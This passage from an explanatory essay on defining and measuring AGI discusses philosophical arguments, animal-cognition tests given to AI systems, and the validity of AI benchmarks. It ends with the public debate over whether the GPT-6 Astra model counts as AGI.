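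Searle's argument is about understanding, and he never denies that the room gives the right answers. The argument therefore has no bearing on definitions of AGI that deliberately leave understanding out, like Gubrud's, or don't mention it, like the one in OpenAI's charter. If a much faster version of the Chinese room could do most paid jobs better than people, it would be AGI under the charter even if nothing in it understood a word. The argument matters more to Pennachin and Goertzel, who wanted a program with thoughts and feelings of its own.

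### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information, such as one that multiplies 13 by 12. At the computational level, we describe what the system works out, which is the product of two numbers. At the algorithmic level, we describe how it represents the numbers and what steps it follows, such as long multiplication or adding 13 twelve times. At the implementation level, we describe what physically carries out the steps, such as neurons or silicon chips.

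Block's machine and Aunt Bertha match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Searle's objection concerns the third level, physical implementation, because the man in the room follows the same program as the computer. He thinks understanding depends on the brain's physical causal powers, though he allows that Martians made of different stuff might have similar powers.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Marr to explain why their framework covers what a system accomplishes and not how. This lets them test systems without favouring any design. It also makes sense because designs change quickly and companies often keep them secret. Requiring a human-like mechanism could exclude a capable system for no good reason.

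Differences in method often show up in behaviour if the test goes far enough. For example, *Representation in large language models* points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't answer 13 × 12. The private questions that Burnell and colleagues favour can therefore expose any real lookup table, though not Block's imaginary one, which already contains every question.

### A test that looks inside

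By contrast, Feather, Khosla and colleagues, in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), would require a system to match people or animals in both behaviour and internal representations. Co-author Aran Nayebi explains in Brain Inspired's *BI 209 Aran Nayebi* (2025) that "representations" here means patterns of activity across many neurons or artificial units, not mental representations in the philosopher's sense.

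No two brains respond identically, so Feather and colleagues allow a model to differ from animals' brains about as much as those brains differ from one another. For instance, researchers record brain activity in several animals looking at the same pictures, then measure how much each animal differs from each of the others and how much the model differs from each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of differences and the model isn't systematically further from the animals than they are from one another. With only a few animals, however, the test could easily miss a real difference.

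Some models come close to matching single areas of the brain. In the part of a macaque's brain that helps it recognise objects, models reach about 90% of the similarity found between one animal and another, but in part of the frontal cortex they fall far short. No model matches a whole brain, because none matches human or animal behaviour closely enough.

This test would be much too strict as a definition of AGI. Block's Martians would fail it, and so would any machine with superhuman abilities, because those abilities would distinguish it from a person. But Feather and colleagues designed the test to judge models of the brain, and there it is reasonable to care about the mechanism, since a model could predict everything a mouse does and still be a poor explanation of how the mouse does it.

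### Competence and performance

Even researchers who care only about what a system can do need to distinguish its competence (its underlying ability) from its performance on a particular occasion. In Chomsky's view, people who know a language have the competence to understand sentences of any length, but their performance falls short because their memory, attention and lifespan are limited.

Block considers using this idea against his own machine. If we ignore boredom, forgetting and death, a person could presumably keep up a sensible conversation for ever, while the machine would run out of stored replies. Block agrees, but points out that we can't describe such a person without separating the mechanism for language from memory and motivation. Competence in Chomsky's sense is therefore a claim about a person's internal workings, so a strict behaviourist can't appeal to it.

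A system may have an ability but fail a test of it because of the test's format. Burnell and colleagues say that quirks in the structure of a task can lower or raise the scores of both people and AI systems, so they want each ability tested in several formats. For example, models solved Raven's puzzles better when the puzzles were presented in words than in pictures.

A system may also succeed by taking a shortcut. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, looked for key words and ranked them. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it gave a stock reply about fathers, such as asking what else came to mind. According to Block, the secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) imagines a robot with a table that predicts everything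 a woman called Val would say. Because Val would pass a false-belief test, the robot could pass it too, even though it can't think about anyone's beliefs.

Researchers can test whether a system failed because of the format or succeeded by using a shortcut. If the format is to blame, the system should succeed when they ask for the same ability in another way. If it used a shortcut, it should fail when they change the task so that the shortcut no longer works. Without these tests, it is tempting to use only half of the distinction, as when an enthusiast blames every failure on the format or a sceptic puts every success down to a shortcut.

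### What each definition is committed to

Block argues that his machine could in principle control a robot, since a body can tell apart only finitely many sights and sounds in a given time. Suppose someone built such a robot with stored responses for every situation, copied from a brilliant worker who learns quickly. Different definitions of AGI, and of the intelligence it requires, would classify the robot differently.

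| Definition | What it depends on | Would the robot qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Work done, and autonomy | Yes |
| Levels of AGI | Performance and generality | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter | Rewards earned across environments | High score, while the table lasts |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Results on tests of ten abilities | Yes |
| Burnell and colleagues | Results on ten faculties, compared with people | Yes |
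| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Speed of learning new tasks | Yes, if it appears to learn fast enough |
| Chollet | Skill, relative to priors and experience | No |
| Wang | Adapting with limited knowledge and resources | No |

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent only on how well it performs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score as its formal measure of progress in AI, so that measure also depends only on behaviour.

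Hendrycks and colleagues are less consistent, because they score systems on their behaviour but object to workarounds such as using notes in place of memory.

Chollet's definition excludes Block's robot because all its solutions are built in, which its behaviour alone may not reveal. But the ARC-AGI-3 score depends only on behaviour, so the robot would get full marks by using a stored move for every possible screen. ARC Prize can accept this because no real machine could store that many moves, so one that plays unfamiliar games well must be working out at least some of its moves.

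## How AI systems do on tests made for animals

It is often hard to tell from behaviour alone how a subject solved a problem, a difficulty that psychologists who study animals have faced for more than a century. A rat that runs straight to food may remember where the food is or may be following its smell. Researchers in comparative cognition, the experimental study of mental abilities across animal species, therefore design tasks in which a subject with the ability being tested would behave differently from one using a shortcut. Some of them now give these tasks to AI systems. The results help to check the claim behind the animal standard, that today's AI lacks abilities that even a cat or a squirrel has.

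### Clever Hans and the hidden treat

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner said or wrote a sum, and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. Hans couldn't add, but he was responding to subtle cues that his owner gave without realising it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed this by having people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, which Hans usually got wrong. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) uses the case to warn AI researchers against crediting a system with more ability than it has.

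Another psychologist, Conwy Lloyd Morgan, had already proposed a rule against such mistakes in 1894. According to Morgan's canon, we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one explains it just as well. Morgan's dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog discover this by accident and slowly get better at it, but a visitor who saw only the finished skill might have thought that the dog understood latches.

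Researchers can also credit an animal with too little. Early experiments suggested that dogs lacked object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. The experimenter put a treat in a small container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to look behind the screen. Later experiments showed that the container had distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the treat. Other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. Morgan's canon would not have helped, because it favours the simpler explanation that dogs can't track hidden things, which is probably wrong.

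AI researchers have made both kinds of mistake. Image-recognition programs seemed to recognise objects as people do, until researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could make them fail. The programs relied mostly on superficial features such as texture. LLMs seemed unable to add very large numbers. A model reads a long number in chunks of several digits, which can make it hard to line up the columns. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz point out that models add much better when researchers reduce this problem.

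### A virtual animal laboratory

Most experiments for animals need a body, so researchers built a computer game that gives a program a simple one, described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023). The player, who can be a person or a program, moves around a fenced square 40 times as wide as the player. Touching a green sphere earns points and ends the round. Touching a yellow sphere earns points without ending the round, and touching a red one loses points and ends it. The player also loses points as time passes. Researchers add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks to recreate laboratory experiments.

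The standard set has 900 tasks, made up of 300 experiments in three versions each, and arranged in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. Level 1 only requires going to the food. Level 3 adds obstacles, level 8 tests memory for hidden objects, and level 10 requires tools.

In one hidden-object task, the player can't move at first and sees a blue wall. A green sphere drops behind the wall, out of sight. When the player can move again, no green is visible, so a program that has only learned to steer towards green has no target, while one that has kept track of the sphere goes behind the wall and collects it. A program might also find the sphere by luck while wandering, so a single success is weak evidence that it kept track. Researchers have therefore built more than 12,000 tasks of this general kind.

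### Children, competition programs and early chatbots

In 2019 developers entered about 60 programs in a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. They knew which objects might appear but not what the tasks would be. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compares 30 of these programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. The children had twice as long, to allow for slower reactions. On average the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, where they had to go to the food or choose the better of two rewards, but the children did better on all the other levels. Both groups did badly with tools.

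Some of the programs had probably learned shortcuts. Their scores on the basic task of going to the food changed sharply when the floor, walls and ceiling were oddly coloured, which shouldn't affect a player that can recognise food. The researchers also saw signs of shortcuts in a detour task with a Y-shaped maze, but that evidence is weak. They compared scores on an ordinary Y-maze with scores on two variants, which differed only in where the player and the food started. The two comparisons gave *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.05, just either side of the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

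The children's average was also below the average pass mark, although animals can solve real versions of these tasks. Steering with arrow keys may have made the tasks harder. It is also easy to overestimate how simple a task is for people. A crow called Betty became famous in 2002 for bending a wire into a hook to get food, but children don't reliably think of doing this until they are 8 to 10.

*A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) gave the same 40 tasks to LLMs for the first time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received a picture of the scene and replied with commands such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forward 10". They completed some tasks in the first two levels and very few after that. The children did better at every level, and the models never beat the ten best programs from 2019.

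This may be like the case of the dogs. A model received a new picture only after it had finished a set of commands, so if it turned all the way round it could miss food that had been directly to its right. Models often lined up with a sphere almost correctly and then walked past it. To save money, Mecattaf and colleagues limited each model to 30 sets of commands per task and started it afresh each time, while the children could learn from one task to the next. Clumsy controls could therefore explain the models' failures as much as a lack of common sense about objects. Nobody seems to have published Animal-AI results for the models of 2026, which are far more capable, so the old scores are mainly of historical interest.

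### Rodent experiments as text

More recent models have taken tests based on experiments with mice and rats. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine of these experiments into small maps made of text characters, where, for example, a # is a wall and an arrow is the player. The model can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. In the operant chamber, it has to find out which of two levers brings a reward. In the shuttle box, a signal warns that something unpleasant is about to happen, and the model has to learn to move to the other compartment in time. In another task, the model sees a symbol, waits, and then gets a reward for choosing a different one. The other six are four kinds of maze, a pool with a hidden platform, and a pair of chambers, only one of which brings rewards.

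The instructions are the same for all nine. They tell the model that it is in a behavioural experiment and should collect as much reward as possible, but not what earns a reward. They also give the model general advice that a mouse cannot be given, such as to repeat whatever brought a reward and to keep track of its position. The model chooses up to eight actions at a time, sees its last five exchanges and can keep notes of up to 500 characters.

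Bugaud tested 13 models, seven from Anthropic and OpenAI and six open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The table gives the average success rate over the nine experiments for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, the best open-weight model and the comparisons.

| Player | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
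| Rodents (estimate) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (best open-weight) | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |
| Simple learning program | 31.2% |

The simple learning program keeps a table of which actions have worked in which situations. It averaged less than random play because it failed every spatial maze, but it scored 98% in the operant chamber and 100% in the shuttle box. Most of the company models scored only 10–40% in the shuttle box, a task that rats can learn, although one open-weight model reached 95%. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models were too cautious about acting early on.

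### Remembering which arms are empty

The radial arm maze separated the models most clearly. It has eight corridors, or arms, leading out from the centre, and four of them contain food. An efficient player visits each of those four once. To do this, it has to remember where it has already been during the current run, which is different from learning a fixed route. After a rat has eaten the food in arms 2 and 5, for example, the maze looks the same to it as before, so it has to rely on memory to avoid going back to them.

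Bugaud estimates that rodents succeed in 70% of runs. The best open-weight model succeeded in 10%, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 90% and Opus 4.7 reached 100%. GPT-4.1 scored zero, mostly because it repeatedly stayed where it was. A run can take more than 20 steps, so earlier visits may drop out of the exchanges available to the model, which then has to rely on notes such as "arms 2 and 5 done". All the models had the same access to notes and past exchanges, so a lack of storage doesn't explain why the weaker ones failed. Bugaud concludes that nothing about the basic design of LLMs prevents them from solving the maze.

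That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 has a better working memory than a rat, since a rat can't take notes. The text version also doesn't explicitly penalise going back into an empty arm, while the 70% for rodents refers to runs without such mistakes. A model may also recognise the maze from the many scientific papers about it and know in advance what to do.

### How good the comparison with rodents is

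No mouse or rat has played these text games, so Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published experiments, which often measured something else, such as the length of a mouse's path to the platform. He calls the figures order-of-magnitude reference points. The shuttle-box figure of 70%, for example, comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while sedentary rats reached about 53%. The comparison favors the rodents in one respect, because their figures were measured after 4 to 30 training sessions, while the models had no previous training in the task.

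Other features make the tests easier for the models. In a real Morris water maze, a mouse swims around a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and over several sessions it uses landmarks to learn where the platform is. In the text version, the platform appears on the map as a symbol. A route-finding program that heads for the symbol succeeds every time, without learning or remembering anything.

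Bugaud also showed each experiment as a map from above, a close-up centred on the player and a rough first-person scene, and counted only the view in which each model did best. This raises scores even if the views are equally hard. A model that succeeded half the time in every view, with ten trials in each, would score about 63% on average. Counting only the map from above lowers the models' scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, so it might not beat the rodent figure.

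The company models mostly had only ten trials per experiment in each view, so an overall score is based on 90 trials. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 78 of them, and 71 successes would have matched the rodents' score. Its perfect score in the radial arm maze is based on only ten trials, so its true success rate there could plausibly be as low as about 72%.

The settings affect scores even more than the number of trials does. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57% when it could see only its latest exchange and 20% when it had to choose 16 actions at a time. Some of this difference is probably noise, because the model scored 31%, 42%, 46% and 47% in four runs with what appear to be the same default settings. Bugaud accepts that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface. The results are good evidence that the best models can work out what earns a reward in several simple experiments, but not that they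 outperform rodents.

### Mice and machines in the same maze

Matching mazes allow a fairer comparison of animals and machines. *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a branching maze that mice had explored in complete darkness. People explored a virtual copy in which they could see only a step or two ahead. In an hour, people collected an average of 16.4 rewards and mice 18.6. About 30% of the people and 30% of the mice had a sudden insight, after which they found their way much more efficiently.

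OpenAI's o1-mini collected no rewards when it was given information only about its immediate surroundings. When the researchers also gave it its coordinates and direction, it collected a few in 600 steps, still fewer than the average person or mouse. Those steps took about seven hours and cost $15. But o1-mini was a small model even for its time, so this result probably doesn't apply to current models.

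Similar scores can also come from very different behaviour. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, put thirsty mice in an arena where they had to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any mouse it caught. They then trained a program by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the arena. The mice reached the water without being caught in 86% of runs, and the program in about 80%. But the mice explored 77% of the arena, often waited at the entrance and mostly kept to the walls. The program explored 21% and went straight for the goal, even when this took it close to the robot. The mice learned to avoid the robot after one puff of air, while the program needed several.

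Han and colleagues attribute this to the program's lack of an instinct for self-preservation. A more mundane explanation is that they had set the penalty for getting caught equal to the reward for reaching the water, so a slightly shorter route could be worth some risk. Mice have evolved to treat a pursuer as a threat to their lives. When the researchers made bad experiences count 200 times as much in training and discouraged actions with uncertain results, the overlap between the program's routes and the mice's rose from 21% to 86%. Much of the original difference therefore came from how much weight the program's training gave to danger, not from how well it could find its way. That difference would have made the original program fail the embodied Turing test of Zador and colleagues, even though it reached the water almost as often as the mice did.

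### What this means for the animal standard

In CheeseBench, the best models can discover within a session what brings a reward, change what they do and keep track of what they have already tried. These results count against the view of LeCun and Sutton, who doubt that a system trained on text can cope with an unfamiliar situation as an animal does, by acting and learning from what happens. ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence against their view, because people played the same games and most of the games were private.

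The results are further evidence against treating animal-level ability as a milestone on the way to human level. Models could write essays and computer programs before they could solve the radial arm maze, and some that solved it still did worse than rats in the shuttle box.

Supporters of the animal standard can fairly reply that CheeseBench leaves out most of what makes a mouse impressive. The AI system gets a text map instead of having to perceive its surroundings, and it moves with a single word. A real mouse has to feel its way along a wall in the dark, or swim. Each trial is also limited to 500 steps or fewer, so the test can't show whether a system would keep learning for months. The scores give little reason to reconsider the view that general intelligence requires an animal's bodily skill or lifelong learning.

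### Skill with a body

Robots provide some evidence about bodily skill. They still struggle in unstructured surroundings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), although driverless cars are an exception. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs could control simulated robots and one real four-legged robot. In some tests the model moved the joints itself or wrote a program to do so. In others it gave instructions such as "walk forward" to a controller, a separate program that could already make the robot walk.

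Models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 adjustments a second, but the models could make only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model generated its next adjustment. Even then, no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor, and the best models kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. With direct control of a robot arm, the most successful model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove.

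The models did better with help. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it had a cursor that showed what was being pointed at and how far away that was. Models could guide the four-legged robot through simple courses when a controller handled the walking, but they tended to lose track of where the robot was. Telling them which way it was facing usually helped more than giving them extra views of the scene.

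Navigating from a clean map is clearly different from navigating through a camera, and none of the models could guide the real robot through one lap of the office corridors. One steered toward a glass door that reflected its target. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in nine out of ten runs of the text version of the radial arm maze, but it misjudged a small bin as safely out of the robot's way. The robot walked into the bin and dragged it along with one leg.

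This is another example of Moravec's paradox. But it isn't obvious that a model should have to control every joint itself, since an animal's brain doesn't. Circuits in the spinal cord produce much of the rhythm of walking. If a model and a walking controller count as one system, it already has some bodily skill, though much less than a cat. The tests date from July 2026 and don't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, but Berman and colleagues found that each generation was generally better than the last.

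### Learning that lasts

The robot tests also included some learning from experience, but over short periods. In a task where the model had to plan a whole route from a map before setting off, Mythos Preview did well after seeing one practice run, but on a longer course 20 practice runs weren't enough. With the robot arm, deleting most of the record of earlier steps in an attempt usually made little difference, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the last few steps.

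The board game Earthborne Rangers provides a longer test. Players explore a wilderness and try to complete up to 21 objectives, and an experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the section used. A model plays it ten times, can keep notes between games, and is scored on the better of its last two games. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported almost no sign of learning. Models began fairly well, but they kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few new strategies.

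That finding is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing a model's score with all ten games to its score with only two. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models had completed two or three more. The best models now score above the median of the 13 people who completed the same test and occasionally match the best of them.

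These models still learn through their notes, which is the kind of workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues object to. Ten games are also too few to show how long such notes keep working. A squirrel's surroundings change with the seasons, and its experience isn't divided into rounds. In a comparable test, researchers would leave one AI system in a changing environment for a year and check whether it handled the second winter better than the first.

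## What benchmark scores can and cannot settle

The company would probably replace the system before a year-long test ended. Benchmarks give results within days, so people mostly use benchmark scores to argue about AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, much of the argument was about its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3.

A benchmark score records what a system did on particular tasks. The inference from that score that the system can reason, or could do an accountant's job, can be wrong even if the score is accurate.

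### From a score to an ability

The tasks in a benchmark are only a sample of what a system might have to do. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, 240 projects stand in for a huge variety of freelance work. If *p* is the share of tasks a system completes and *n* is the number of tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For the best score so far, 41.3%, the margin of error is six points either way. But the formula assumes a random sample, and benchmark tasks are rarely chosen at random. The index leaves out projects that require conversation with the client, and the margin of error doesn't account for that missing work. LLMs also add noise, because the same system can get very different results when it repeats a complex task, as Burnell and colleagues point out.

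A benchmark's mix of tasks also affects which model scores higher. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*). Suppose a specialist model gets 60% of the mathematics right and 20% of everything else, while an all-rounder gets 30% and 40%. The specialist wins by 36.4% to 35.9%, although it is worse at every other subject. If mathematics made up only 10% of the exam, the all-rounder would win by 39% to 24%.

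A test's format can raise or lower a score. Someone who knows 40% of the answers on a test with four options per question will guess about a quarter of the rest correctly and score about 55%. If she has to write the answers, she will score 40%. Other formats hide an ability, as presenting Raven's puzzles to models as pictures seems to have done.

A model may also have seen the answers. LLMs train on much of the Internet, where a benchmark's questions often end up along with their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would get a share *a* of the others right, then

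score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

A model that can solve half of a benchmark's problems without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth, scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. People outside the company that built the model seldom know the memorised share, and the company may not know it either. Testers can roughly estimate it by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and measuring how far the score falls.

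Private questions prevent memorisation, but a company can still train its model on similar ones. Practice on olympiad problems, for example, might make a model better at mathematics in general or only at olympiad problems. The olympiad score would be the same either way, so someone has to test the model on other mathematics to find out. Riemer and Peter compare this kind of training to cramming, and argue that a person who studies for a test gains understanding, while a model only gets better at that test. Their claim is too sweeping, because it rules out the possibility that the model improves more generally.

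### Construct validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before AI researchers did. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what developers should investigate before publishing a test. It had to distinguish four types of validity, including construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) later explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

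Some tests hardly need a theory. To find out whether someone can type 60 words a minute, we can ask her to type for a minute. But nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Psychologists call such qualities constructs, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

Cronbach and Meehl's method is to work out what else should be true if the test measures the right thing, and then to check. They called the resulting web of predictions a nomological network. For a test of a machine's reasoning, the network might include these predictions:

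- Models that do well should also do well on reasoning tests in other formats.
- Scores should depend much less on how many obscure facts a model knows.
- Rewording the questions should make little difference.
- High scorers should cope better with unfamiliar problems at work.

If a theory of reasoning makes a prediction about test scores and the prediction fails, either the test doesn't measure reasoning or the theory is wrong. If most such predictions hold, a high score is good evidence of reasoning ability, even though the test samples only part of it.

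Riemer and Peter's example of the bar exam shows why researchers have to repeat this work for machines. A student who passes will probably make a competent lawyer, partly because she has other abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as calming a nervous client. An LLM that passes may lack those abilities. Its score may still predict, say, how well it drafts contracts, and researchers could check this by comparing models' exam scores with the quality of their contracts. Riemer and Peter therefore go too far when they conclude that for AI the exam measures only performance on the exam.

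AI researchers often don't check whether a benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on LLM benchmarks from leading conferences and called for better practices and reporting standards. It warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be "irrelevant or even misleading", and it includes a checklist for benchmark designers.

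A test borrowed from psychology may not measure what it is meant to measure, even in people. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Checking a network of predictions is also harder with AI models than with people. Between March and November 2026, for instance, the best scores rose on both ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index. We would expect this if both benchmarks drew on a general ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, but also if newer models were bigger and better trained and had improved at many unrelated things at once.

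### Tests built to be failed

Designers can also affect a benchmark's results by choosing which tasks to reject. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, on subjects as obscure as hummingbird tendons. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1% and o1 scored 8%.

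Those scores are a poor measure of how much the models knew. Suppose experts write 10,000 questions and a model can answer 8,000 of them. The organisers discard those and publish the remaining 2,000 as the exam. The model scores zero, although it could answer 80% of the original questions. A slightly better model can answer the same 8,000 and 500 more. The score rises from 80% to 85% on the original questions, but from 0% to 25% on the published exam.

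The procedure is also unfair to the models that the organisers use for filtering. If a rival could also answer 8,000 of the original questions, but 7,600 of them were ones the organisers threw away and 400 were ones they kept, it would score 20% on the exam, while the equally knowledgeable filtering model would score zero.

By January 2026 the best score was 38.3%, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. AGI Society gives 57.2% for Astra, which could use tools. These are real gains on hard questions, but the filtering makes their size difficult to judge. Riemer and Peter thought the models had only become better at the kinds of questions in the exam. Anthropic's models have since solved open problems in physics, which nobody could have put in an exam with an answer key, so at least some of the progress extended beyond those kinds of questions. The exam's creators said that a high score wouldn't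 on its own indicate AGI.

ARC Prize filtered its games in the opposite direction, leaving out those that too few people could finish. A benchmark of tasks that people can do and machines can't will always show people ahead, just as a benchmark of long division and chess would show machines ahead. Such a test can show what AI still lacks, but the size of the gap in scores doesn't measure how far AI is from human intelligence overall.

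### The model or the whole system

An LLM needs software, called a harness, to play a game or fill in a spreadsheet, so a score on either task measures the model and harness together. That is why Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

To compare models fairly, ARC Prize runs every company's model in the same standard harness. The model sees everything it needs to solve the game, but has to decide for itself what to write down. This limits how much help it can get. Otherwise, a clever programmer could put much of the solution into the harness, and the score would partly measure the programmer's work. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

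Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system rather than the model alone. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and it may be impossible to separate the model from the rest. Even if testers could separate them, they would learn little about the product that people use. Tests of human reasoning likewise measure a brain whose different systems, including memory, work together.

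The standard harness comes close to doing that because it discards Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, while the provider's harness keeps it. With the provider's harness, Astra was about 3.7 times as fast and scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. This suggests that the standard harness partly measured how well Astra could keep notes.

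ARC Prize tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no notepad or programming tools.

A company choosing between products should look at complete systems, while a researcher comparing models needs a common harness. For claims about AGI, the most important question is whether the harness contains knowledge of the particular test. The Duke University harness did, because its designers had seen some of the games. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning would be just as useful for doing a tax return, so it is more like memory than advance knowledge of the test. On this view, Astra's 99.9% score was a fair measure of what it could do.

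### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with either the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it. When a reporter at the launch briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied, according to Siegler, that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

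Brockman came closest to stating a criterion when the Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI would require continuous learning. He said that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing the model or by writing notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree, since they regard such notes as a workaround.

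Jensen Huang was much less cautious. On 6 September, three days after the launch, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*), but his September post didn't mention that standard, and nobody had shown Astra meeting it. Huang also had a financial interest, because OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (The Next Web, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*). That is a good reason to check his claim, which is hard to do without a definition.

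ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, even though the most striking evidence came from its own test. This was consistent with its statement when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales objected that ARC-AGI-3 measures only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He said he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human mental abilities, and he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but one such failure would count only against a definition that requires every human ability, and Brockman hadn't claimed that Astra had them all.

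Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. But this makes the claim that Astra is AGI unsupported rather than false, since nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI without a way to measure it.

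Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But Marcus called the model itself, Astra, impressive in passages that gleem quotes in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He was especially pleased that it represented the games with explicit symbols and rules, as he had long argued AI should. He said, however, that the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, where answers are harder to check.

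The research company Forrester looked at much the same evidence and decided that AGI had arrived in a "barely competent" form. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals in different fields by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building tools. Publishing these criteria in advance prevented Forrester from fitting them to the result. But one of its reasons is weaker than it looks. Forrester cites the software libraries Astra wrote during play alongside the 62.7% score, but that score came from the standard harness, while ARC Prize observed the libraries in PRO-LONG, which let Astra run code.

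Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is an earlier model than Astra, so this isn't evidence about Astra.

Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). By his rule of thumb, they should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth that investors expect. Astra's release hardly moved them. This is useful evidence about whether investors expect an economic transformation, but rates would also stay low if investors were wrong, or if they expected companies to take decades to adopt a very capable system.

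### Other proposed tests

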